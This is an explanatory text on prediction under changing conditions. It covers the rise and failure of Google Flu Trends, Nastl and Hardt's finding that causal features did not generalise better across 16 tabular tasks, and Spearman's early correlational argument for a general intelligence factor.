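Estimating how much flu is going around is closer to the umbrella problem than to the pneumonia one, because publishing an estimate of this week's flu level barely changes that level. The estimate can still fail if the correlation behind it changes. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated current flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. At first its estimates were good in ordinary winters, but they missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in January 2013 they reached more than twice the official level.

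### From 50 million queries to one equation

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of patient visits that are for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). These figures appear one to two weeks late, while Google can count searches within about a day. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) therefore tried to use searches to estimate the CDC's figure before the CDC published it.

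They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches in every week from 2003 to 2008. They then tested every query, whatever its topic, in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. For each region they had 128 weeks of CDC figures, up to March 2007. They fitted a query's model on 96 of these weeks and correlated its estimates for the other 32 with the CDC's figures. They did this four times, leaving out each week once. To score a query, they applied a standard transformation to its 36 correlations, four from each region, and averaged the results.

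To decide how many queries to use, the researchers added up the top-scoring ones and checked how well the sum matched CDC figures not used in the fitting. The top 45 gave the best match, and all of them concerned flu or related topics such as cold remedies, antibiotics or bronchitis. But 19 of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added.

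The final model has a single input:

logit(I(t)) = α logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that are for influenza-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Ginsberg and colleagues estimated one coefficient α for the whole country from 1,152 data points. When the shares are small, a given percentage rise in Q(t) always raises the estimate of I(t) by a fixed percentage, whatever made people search.

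The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the weeks used for fitting. In 42 later weeks not used to build the model, the average was 0.97, and the lowest correlation among the nine regions was 0.92. This was a proper test on new data, but it covered only one ordinary winter. A high correlation also doesn't rule out errors in the overall level. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

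### A missed pandemic and a doubled winter

Swine flu reached the United States in the spring of 2009, when flu is normally rare. Over that first wave, the CDC's weekly figures exceeded the level expected for the time of year by a total of 10.3 percentage points, and Google's by a total of 0.3 (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

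Researchers from Google and the CDC examined the same failure in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found that the correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave. Their exclusion of two weeks of extraordinary media attention may have lowered the second number, since Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the early wave. The model's estimates could rise and fall with the outbreak and still miss nearly all of its size. In the autumn wave the correlation rose to 0.92, but the typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic.

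Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new model used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one. It matched the first wave well, as expected, since Google had fitted it on data that included that wave. Olson and colleagues compared such retrospective fits with performance in live use. At the national level, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.73 for its replacement. In New York, the original model's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

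The replacement then began to overestimate. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was about 65% too high, but there was little flu at the time, so the gap was only 1.1 percentage points and attracted little attention. A year later flu was common and the gap was obvious. For the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%. The CDC's figure had peaked that winter at 6.1%, three weeks before Google's.

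### Queries that followed the winter

One explanation is that, with 50 million candidate queries to search through, some would match flu levels by chance. If every query were random noise, most correlations with flu over 128 independent weeks would lie within 0.1 of zero, but the highest of the 50 million would be about 0.46. Flu levels in neighbouring weeks are similar, so the actual 128 weeks, drawn from four winters, contain far less information than 128 independent weeks would. If they were worth only 20 independent observations, the highest correlation from noise alone would be about 0.9.

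Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against this by favouring queries that matched flu in all nine regions, since a random query is much less likely to do so. They also reasoned that top queries that looked unrelated to flu would have been evidence against the method. These checks work against pure chance but offer little protection against seasonal queries, because every region has a winter and the 42 test weeks included one too. The basketball queries show that the method could pick up such cases, though the cut-off at 45 queries happened to exclude them.

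The 2009 data support a milder version of this explanation. Cook and colleagues report that complications of flu, such as pneumonia, accounted for 42% of the search volume in the original model. Searches for "symptoms of pneumonia" and "symptoms of bronchitis" had followed the CDC's figures closely in earlier years but fell well below those figures during the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow them. The queries that failed were related to flu, but the relationship depended on the usual winter pattern of illness. This explanation does not work for 2013, because queries that merely followed the calendar would have predicted an average winter, and the model predicted one twice as bad as the real one.

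### Changes in the search engine and in its users

Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine caused the overestimates. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun to suggest additional searches alongside its results, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. These changes could lead someone with an ordinary cold to search for flu. The timing fits, since the long run of high estimates began in August 2011. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell with Google's errors. But this evidence is only correlational, and outsiders could not test the idea properly because Google kept its list of queries secret.

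In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) attribute the error to heavy news coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13, which they say made healthy people worry and search. Publicity can have this effect. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately, which is one reason Google kept the rest secret. The system had a filter for sudden spikes, but its designers expected spikes to last three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season.

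Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. They think the coverage was probably no heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic. Google's chart of news volume seems to start in 2010, so it leaves both out. A burst of news in 2013 also doesn't explain why the estimates were 65% too high a year earlier.

The evidence that people changed what they searched for is better for 2009, because Cook and colleagues could see the queries. Among the searches in the replacement model, names for flu rose from 3% before the pandemic to 11% in the first wave, while specific symptoms fell from 39% to 28%. The official figures may have shifted too, as there is some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. That would change the relation between searches and visits even if nobody searched differently.

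The cause of the later overestimates is still unsettled. A news story and a prompt from the search engine both increase the number of flu searches per sick person, so a record of total searches and doctor visits can't separate their effects.

### Repairs that needed no diagnosis

Several groups found ways to reduce the errors without deciding what had caused them. The simplest, a "recency heuristic" that Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested, ignores searches and has no parameters to fit. It estimates that this week's share of flu-related visits equals the latest CDC figure, which is normally the previous week's.

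Other methods keep Google's estimates but combine them with past official figures. Lazer and colleagues used a regression on Google's current estimate, the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier, Google's recent errors and the week of the year. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on Google's current estimate and on Google's and the CDC's figures for the three previous weeks.

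Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) went back to the individual queries in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Their model, ARGO, uses past flu levels and the frequencies of 100 search terms. It re-estimates all the coefficients every week from the latest two years of data, so a query that stops tracking flu soon loses its weight. A penalty like the lasso's sets most of the coefficients to zero. On average ARGO kept 14 of the 100 terms, which suggests that many of the others had mainly carried seasonal information already contained in past flu levels.

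| Method | Period and measure of error | Its error | Google's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency rule (Katsikopoulos and colleagues) | 2007–2015, average absolute error in percentage points | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Google plus lagged official data (Lazer and colleagues) | 30 weeks of 2013–14, average absolute error in percentage points | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| Google corrected by random forest (Kandula and Shaman) | Four seasons, average squared error, with Google's set to 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
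| ARGO (Yang and colleagues) | 2009–2015, typical error as a multiple of the recency rule's | 0.61 | 2.22 |

The rows show each method's advantage over Google, but they can't be used to rank the methods because they cover different periods and use different measures. The second row is the least certain because it covers only 30 weeks and the national difference was not statistically significant, although the improvement across the ten regions was.

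The recency rule did better than Google, but the main test slightly favored the rule because it used the CDC's final figures, which are revised for weeks after they are first published. With the figures available at the time, the rule's error was 0.27, still lower than Google's 0.42. The rule also can't detect a change in flu levels, because it always estimates that there has been none. Yang and colleagues compared the week-to-week changes in each method's estimates with those in the CDC's figures, and found correlations of 0.44 for the recency rule, 0.71 for Google and 0.76 for ARGO. Google's searches thus contained useful information about when flu was rising or falling, even while the estimated level was badly wrong.

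Combining the two sources therefore works well. According to *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google's estimates to a constantly refitted model of past flu levels reduced the model's average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data each refit used. Kandula and Shaman conclude that critics had overstated the failure of Google Flu Trends, which its developers had offered as a supplement to official surveillance. Kandula and Shaman's correction to Google's estimates reduced the average squared error by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when the original estimates were badly wrong.

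However, refitting has to be frequent. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. Copeland and colleagues admit that Google had not, because the 2009 model had seemed to perform well. They calculated that refitting the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the worst estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removes only 39% of the gap to the CDC's 4.52%. A method that gave each query its own coefficient would have lowered the estimate to 5.82%.

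ARGO, which is refitted weekly, did better, but refitting corrects an error only after it has appeared. ARGO underestimated flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic and recovered the following week by shifting weight from past flu levels to searches. It placed the peak of the 2012–13 season one week off, while Google was off by about four weeks. Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change in the search engine would still harm ARGO's estimates, though they expect ARGO to recover quickly.

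### Search data since Google Flu Trends

Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015, after two more revisions, but researchers continued to use its search data. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) reports that from 2009 to 2018, a regional version of ARGO had an error 30% lower than the best alternative tested.

More recent work shows that the data can also drift. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) studies Google Trends, the public tool that reports how often people search for a term. The tool draws a new random sample of searches each day and, to protect privacy, reports zero when a term is too rare. A change in its sampling in January 2022 raised the reported volumes, so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. At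 the start of 2024, the number of zeros in the paper's dataset jumped by 40%. Both changes could have happened without any change in how people search or how many are ill.

Djorno and colleagues used these data to forecast weekly hospital admissions for flu. Adding the raw search data to a model of past admissions made the forecasts worse. The researchers then merged search terms whose volumes moved together, which removed many of the zeros. They also smoothed out the noise and subtracted long-term trends. With the cleaned data, the forecasts were 58% more accurate nationally than with no search data, and 24% more accurate for individual states. They tested the forecasts on past seasons, but made sure the smoothing never used data from after the forecast date. None of the steps required them to know why a term's volume had changed.

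How much past data to use is still a matter of judgement. *Sonnet* (2025) trains a neural network for forecasting on the nine seasons before the one to be estimated, whereas ARGO uses two years. A longer window contains more winters but also more outdated search behaviour. Another choice is when to refit the model, which *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examines for forecasts of the computing capacity a company will need. In most cases, refitting only when a statistical test detected a change in the data was about as accurate as refitting every month. After each detection, however, the test needed new data before it could detect another change.

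### Understanding or refitting

One reading of this history is that Google needed to understand why people search. People may search because they are ill, worried or prompted by a website, and the equation treated all these searches alike. On this reading, anyone who had thought about the causes would have expected the relation to change.

Google's researchers, Ginsberg and colleagues, warned in their original paper that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alarm. But they had no way to measure how much worry added to the searches in a given week. In 2013 Google tried to correct for worry by using news coverage to discount some of the searches, and it changed its statistical method at the same time. The errors shrank, but a partly correct or wrong causal explanation was not enough to make the estimates accurate.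 According to Lazer and colleagues, the estimated peak of the next season was still about 30% too high.

The other reading is that Google needed to check its estimates and keep refitting the model. The evidence favours this reading for national estimates in the United States. The CDC published the correct figures within two weeks, so a persistent error in one direction was visible long before January 2013. Corrections that used these figures would have removed most of the error, whether the news or the search engine caused it. Yang and colleagues offer a causal argument for the linear form of their model, but its weekly refits use only correlations.

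Refitting, however, requires a steady supply of official figures. Ginsberg and colleagues hoped that search data might eventually reveal epidemics wherever many people use the web, including places with less surveillance than the United States. In a country that doesn't count flu cases, nobody could have fitted the model or noticed when it went wrong. Google would have had to borrow a formula from another country, and it would have needed some reason to believe that illness leads people in both countries to search the same way before it could trust that formula.

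## Sixteen prediction tasks: causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared predictors that used only causes of the outcome with predictors that used every available variable. They ran the comparison on 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income and voting. The causal predictors did not do better in a new population on any of the tasks. Many researchers expect them to do better, because causes should work the same way in different places even where other correlations change. The causal predictors probably had no advantage partly because the data left out some causes, and variables with no effect on the outcome carried information about the missing ones.

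### Why causes should travel

The barometer's needle predicts storms less reliably where air pressure is rarely low, and not at all when someone pushes the needle down by hand. A forecast based on the pressure itself would still be correct in both cases.

A causal parent of an outcome is a variable that directly causes it, within the set of variables considered. For example, air pressure is a causal parent of storms. Let C be all the causal parents of an outcome Y. A domain is a population or setting with its own joint distribution. If C produces Y by the same process in two domains, and there is no unmeasured confounder, then P(Y | C) is the same in both, even if the domains differ in many other ways. Researchers call this property invariance.

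Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, state the guarantee that follows. Let X stand for the other features (input variables), and let 𝒫 be the set of joint distributions that can arise without a change in how C produces Y. If the noise in Y simply adds to the effect of C, then no predictor f has a smaller value of

max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(C, X))²]

than the causal predictor E[Y | C]. In other words, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error.

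A small example shows why. Let C be a cause with mean 0 and variance 1, let Y be the severity of a disease, equal to C plus noise of variance 1, and let X be a symptom, equal to Y plus more noise of variance 1. Predicting Y from C alone gives an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from both is (C + X)/2, which reduces the error to 0.5. If a drug in a new domain holds the symptom at some value x, however severe the disease is, the same formula has an error of 1.25 + x²/4, which is 1.25 when x is 0, 5.25 when x is 4, and has no upper limit. The error from C alone is still 1.

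The guarantee concerns only the worst case. If few people in the new domain take the drug, the symptom still improves the forecast. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong. The guarantee also assumes that the features include every causal parent, which is rarely true of data about people.

### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

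Nastl and Hardt used tabular data about people's health, work, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models on some domains and tested them on another. For example, they trained the income models on the United States outside New England and tested them on New England, and they tested the hypertension models on people classed as overweight or obese. The number of features ranged from 7 to 7,491.

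The researchers classified the features using published research and, for two hospital tasks, the help of a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, the models used 25 features to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with the disease, and the domains were racial groups.

| Class | Rule | Examples from the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4 features) | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
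| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | Affects the outcome or plausibly does, even if the outcome may also affect it | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise, mental health |
| Anti-causal (6) | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is only "arguably" causal because insulin treatment can make people gain weight, so the influence runs both ways. The strict rule therefore produces a diabetes predictor that uses marital status and past smoking but not weight. Nastl and Hardt acknowledged that such a rule could exclude real causes, so they added the broader class.

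They trained models separately on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features. For each set, they tried 12 to 23 kinds of model, including ensembles of decision trees and neural networks, with 50 settings of each. They chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on data from the training domains, without using data from the new domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 460,000 for further checks.

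### All features did best

Within error bars, models with all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both inside and outside the training domains, and models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the strictly causal ones. Some of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In seven tasks, models with only the strictly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

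Causal features generally didn't make up for their lower accuracy by keeping it steadier in a new domain. The drop in accuracy from the old domain to the new one was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 of the 16 tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for every patient. The accuracy of such a model changes only with the death rate, so it can stay steady even though the model can't identify which patients are at risk. The drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

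The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features. In all five, models that used only the anti-causal features were no better in the training domain than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two they did extremely badly in the new domain. One possible reason these features helped only in combination is that accuracy counts only yes-or-no predictions. If knowing that someone has had a stroke raises their probability of having diabetes from 10% to 30%, the best yes-or-no prediction is still no. For an obese person who starts at 40%, the same evidence could change the prediction to yes.

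Other researchers have found similar results. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that predicts intensive-care patients' outcomes using only direct causes. When its developers let it use all available variables, its predictions on data from outside the training distribution improved further. They suggest that the other variables contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found that careful ordinary fitting matched the best specialised methods.

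### Algorithms that search for causes

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they also tried algorithms that infer causes from the data. Two of these, PC and FCI, use patterns of conditional independence. PC found causes of the outcome in 4 of 14 tasks and FCI in 1 of 14. A third, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training domain. It found causes in 1 of 6 tasks.

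Some of the causes the algorithms found were implausible. PC identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though unemployment more plausibly reduces the weeks worked. None of the algorithms' selections improved on the arguably causal features. The data may not have suited PC and FCI, since Nastl and Hardt had to sort continuous measurements into five bins before running them. Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that learn predictors with stable relations across domains without identifying any causes. In the eight tasks with enough data, these methods never beat the arguably causal features either.

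To check how they had classified the features, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. The only subsets that clearly outperformed the full set came from ASSISTments, an online learning tool. The task there is to predict whether a student will solve a problem on the first attempt, and the domains are schools. All the subsets that did better left out the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding.

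This exception doesn't help the case for causal features, because the skill a problem tests is almost certainly a cause of whether a student solves it. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation. Schools may teach the same skills at different times or to different standards, so a rounding problem could be easy in one school and hard in another. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists are used to causal effects that vary by place. For example, smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee, but much less in California.

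### Unstable causes and missing causes

As Nastl and Hardt say, their results don't contradict the theory, because its assumptions probably don't hold in these data. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. They found that many features labelled causal had a different relation to the outcome in the new domain (concept shift), including race and place of birth in the income task. Many features labelled non-causal had a stable relation to the outcome, so it is unsurprising that they helped prediction.

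Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unmeasured confounders are at work. They illustrate what would happen if the non-causal features were unstable instead. They generate data from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in the training data. If s is still 1 in the new domain, the model with all features predicts better. If s becomes −1, the causal feature alone does better. Suppose that the noise has variance 1, and that b · r has variance v and is unrelated to x. The error with all features is then 1 before the reversal and 1 + 4v after it, while the error with x alone is 1 + v in both cases.

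The example shows how much a reversal can worsen predictions, but its equation generates y from r, so on a causal reading r is also a cause, and its effect changes sign. This resembles the ASSISTments puzzle more than a barometer. The reply is more useful on what Nastl and Hardt could observe. Their causal sets contain only causes that someone recorded, and Machlanski and colleagues agree that data rarely include every cause. The reply therefore defends the theory, but it gives a forecaster with an incomplete dataset little reason to discard the non-causal features.

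### A non-causal feature that stands in for a cause

Zuo and Wang show with a small model how a missing cause can make a non-causal feature useful. The outcome and one of the features are

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y

X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

where C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster observes C₂ and X but not C₁. For example, C₁ could be a bodily state that nobody measures, and X a laboratory test that partly reflects it. X has no effect on Y.

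With C₂ alone, the best forecast of Y is C₂ itself. The error is then C₁ + ε_Y, with an average square of 1 + 1 = 2. Using X as well, the forecaster can add C₂ to X and get C₁ + ε_X, which is a noisy measurement of the missing cause. Signal and noise have equal variance, so the best guess of C₁ is half of this sum. The forecast becomes

C₂ + (X + C₂)/2 = (3C₂ + X)/2

and the error is (C₁ − ε_X)/2 + ε_Y. Its average square is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. X is a proxy, an observed variable that carries information about an unobserved one, and using it removes a quarter of the error.

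If the laboratory switches to a cruder test after the forecaster has fitted the formula, X gains independent noise of variance δ². The formula gives X a weight of one half, so the average squared error rises by δ²/4, to 1.5 + δ²/4. Once δ² exceeds 2, the forecaster would predict better without the proxy. The table compares this change with others, none of which alters the equation for Y.

| Change after fitting | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
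|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C₂ becomes more variable | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| X gains noise of variance 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X gains noise of variance 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

When the mean of C₁ rises, the predictor that uses only the cause C₂ does much worse. The effect of C₂ on Y hasn't changed, but the average of Y at each value of C₂ has risen by 2, and this rise can't be detected from C₂. X rises along with C₁ and corrects half of the error. A hidden cause can thus produce what Machlanski and colleagues observed, because it can make the relation between a genuine cause and the outcome unstable, and a non-causal feature can then make the forecast more robust.

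A noisier proxy does harm because its weight is outdated. If the forecaster could refit the formula after the test changed, X would get a smaller weight. The error would then be 1.75 at δ² = 2 and 1.9 at δ² = 8, both below 2. But refitting requires outcomes from the new domain, as it did for flu.

The barometer's owner relies on a proxy too. Someone who used only causes would have to ignore the needle and forecast a storm with probability 0.28 every day. In the region where pressure is low on only 10% of days, that forecast has an average squared error of 0.149. The shift has made the needle-based forecasts of 0.63 and 0.13 inaccurate, but their error is still lower, at 0.119.

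### Were the shifts too mild?

Proxies may have predicted well in Nastl and Hardt's tasks because nothing disrupted their correlation with the target. Nastl and Hardt raise the possibility that the domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, which would leave the best predictor unchanged. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), the standard image benchmarks are similar in that a single function of the image is the best classifier in every domain.

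Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks can't test what they are supposed to test. If models gain accuracy in the training domain by exploiting unstable correlations, the most accurate ones should do worse in new domains. But on most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on unstable features, and show that the pattern disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the pattern, so they conclude that the shifts in these datasets never break the correlations that could do harm.

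An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one condition for a benchmark to be a reliable test, which is that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new domain or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In Zuo and Wang's example, the proxy would do better on a benchmark that added noise of variance 1 to X, and the cause would do better on one that added noise of variance 3.

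Real shifts can be this severe. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model learned to detect the tube. Such a model could miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

Nastl and Hardt also name two cases in which causal knowledge might help. One is the pneumonia forecast, which would fail for asthmatics treated at home. In the other, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002, and the models became much less accurate when the hospital changed its record-keeping software in 2008. The models lost little accuracy if the researchers had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. This supports causal modelling only if the groups reflect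 causes better than the raw entries do.

These examples are a good reason to distrust a high benchmark score when an error could be fatal. They are weaker evidence that causal features would have done better in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The audited benchmarks are mostly images, with some text, while the 16 tasks use tables. And if a benchmark counts as a proper test only when it breaks the non-causal correlations, we can't learn from success on it how often those correlations break in practice. The shifts in the 16 tasks, such as new regions, schools and types of insurance, are ordinary changes that many forecasters face. Salaudeen and colleagues propose looking for datasets that span a natural intervention such as a pandemic. These would test causal features against a severe shift that nobody designed to favour them.

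*CAFE* (2026) offers some evidence that correlations can mislead in tabular data too. It tests programs that create new features by combining existing ones, using census data from California to make predictions for Texas and Ohio, and data from 2014 to make predictions for 2018. In two of these three shifts, a program guided by correlations did worse than a model that used only the original features. But the original features were not restricted to causes, so the result suggests caution about elaborate combinations of correlated variables and doesn't show that forecasters should drop non-causal features.

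### Failures that an average hides

A good average in a new domain can also hide a group for whom the predictions get worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the test images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the old collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new one. But for 55,000 of the 71,433 new images the correlation was −0.60, so the models that did better on the old collections tended to do worse on those images. The high overall correlation must have come from the remaining images, on which those models did much better.

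Salaudeen and colleagues found these images with an algorithm that searches for the subset with the lowest correlation. Such a search can produce a pattern by selection alone, so they ran several checks. They chose the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation with another. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets of images kept a strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so the reversal doesn't just reflect difficult cases. Some affected groups were medically recognisable, such as patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

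In a dataset of online comments, about half the test examples could form a subset with a clearly negative correlation, but in one dataset of photographs and drawings only 6% could. The study didn't test causal features, so it doesn't show that they would have given the affected patients better predictions. It does raise the possibility that using all features in Nastl and Hardt's tasks made predictions worse for some identifiable group in the new domain, which their overall accuracies can't confirm or rule out.

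### Choosing features for each domain

If a proxy helps in some domains and hurts in others, a forecaster might do better by deciding in each domain whether to use it. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) looks for a set of features with a low average error and little variation in error across the training domains. The features don't have to be causes. However, the same set is still used for every new domain.

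Zuo and Wang's method can choose a different set of features for each domain. It first fits a predictor for each candidate set, using the pooled data from all training domains. It then learns which predictor works best in which kind of domain, using only properties of the features, such as how much they vary and how strongly they correlate with each other. These properties can be measured in a new domain before its outcomes are known. In the example with C₂ and X, a cruder laboratory test makes X more variable and weakens its correlation with C₂, which is a signal to drop X. To learn this, the method needs some training domains in which the proxy fails, but it needs no information about which features are causes.

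The method was tested on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each of 730 days as a domain and four weather measurements as features. Its average squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for an ordinary regression on all four features and 47.44 for invariant causal prediction. Invariant causal prediction found no set of features with a stable relation to rentals, so it used none of them and predicted the same number every time. Requiring invariance therefore increased the error much more than using a fixed set of imperfect features did.

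A more flexible method, which adjusts the weight of every feature to each day's conditions, did best, with an error of 30.37. But this flexibility can cause large errors in an unfamiliar domain. Zuo and Wang predicted incomes from census data, treating states as domains. Because Alaska's data lay far outside the range of the states used for training, one version of the flexible method had an error of 24.11 there, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression and 0.89 for Zuo and Wang's own method. Across all the states, their method had an error of 0.6140, a negligible improvement on ordinary regression's 0.6165.

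Some shifts cannot be handled by any method that uses only the features. Suppose that X becomes more variable because the variance of the hidden cause C₁ has risen by 8, rather than because the test has become cruder. C₂ and X then have exactly the same joint distribution as if a cruder test had added the same variance to X. But the error with C₂ alone is now 10, and adding X reduces it to 3.5, whereas with the cruder test adding X raises the error from 2 to 3.5. The forecaster should therefore keep the proxy X when C₁ has changed and drop it when the test has, but cannot tell which has happened from any amount of data on C₂ and X. The forecaster could find out from a few observed outcomes in the new domain, or by asking the laboratory whether it has changed its equipment.

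## Spearman's test scores: inferring a general factor from correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman used correlations to argue that an unmeasured cause existed. Schoolboys who were good at one subject tended to be good at the others, and Spearman proposed that all the subjects drew on a single general ability, which psychologists now call g. The correlations fit this proposal well, but they also fit two later theories that don't include a general ability. Under all three theories, a person's total score can predict how they will do at school or at work.

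### What Spearman measured

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, complained that psychologists timed how fast people pressed buttons without showing that this had anything to do with thinking in ordinary life. He wanted to use correlations to measure the connection.

Spearman tested 123 people on how small a difference they could notice between two musical tones, two shades of grey or two weights. They included the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, whom he tested one at a time in his house nearby. To measure these children's intelligence, he used the schoolmaster's ranking of their cleverness in class and the two oldest children's separate rankings of their common sense outside it. At a school that prepared boys for Harrow, he used examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age.

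In the village, each of the three senses correlated positively with each of the three rankings, and the average of these nine correlations was 0.38. Spearman reasoned that the true connection must be stronger, because errors of measurement weaken a correlation. The rankings of intelligence had an average correlation of only 0.55 with one another, and the three senses only 0.25. If each ranking is an imperfect measure of one underlying intelligence, and each sensory test an imperfect measure of one underlying power of discrimination, then the correlation between those two hidden quantities is

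0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.0

Another formula, applied in two ways, gave 1.04 and 0.96. Spearman concluded that whatever the measures of intelligence had in common was the same thing that the senses had in common. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 24 children. If the average correlation between the senses had been 0.35 instead of 0.25, the first formula would have given 0.87.

Spearman's corrections could also reverse a result. Among younger children at the village school, those with a sharper ear for pitch tended to have slightly lower marks for intelligence, a correlation of −0.25. After he corrected for errors of measurement and removed the influence of age, the correlation became +0.41. He admitted that this group provided little information. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, describes Spearman's samples as very small.

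The best-known data come from 22 boys at the preparatory school who were taking music lessons. The table gives the correlations before correction for measurement error.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
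| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and with one exception they fall or stay the same along each row and down each column. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. He inferred that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", that each also has a specific part, and that activities differ in how much they depend on the shared function. He left open what that function was. He estimated that it accounted for 99% of the differences in classics, 74% in mathematics and 19% in judging weights.

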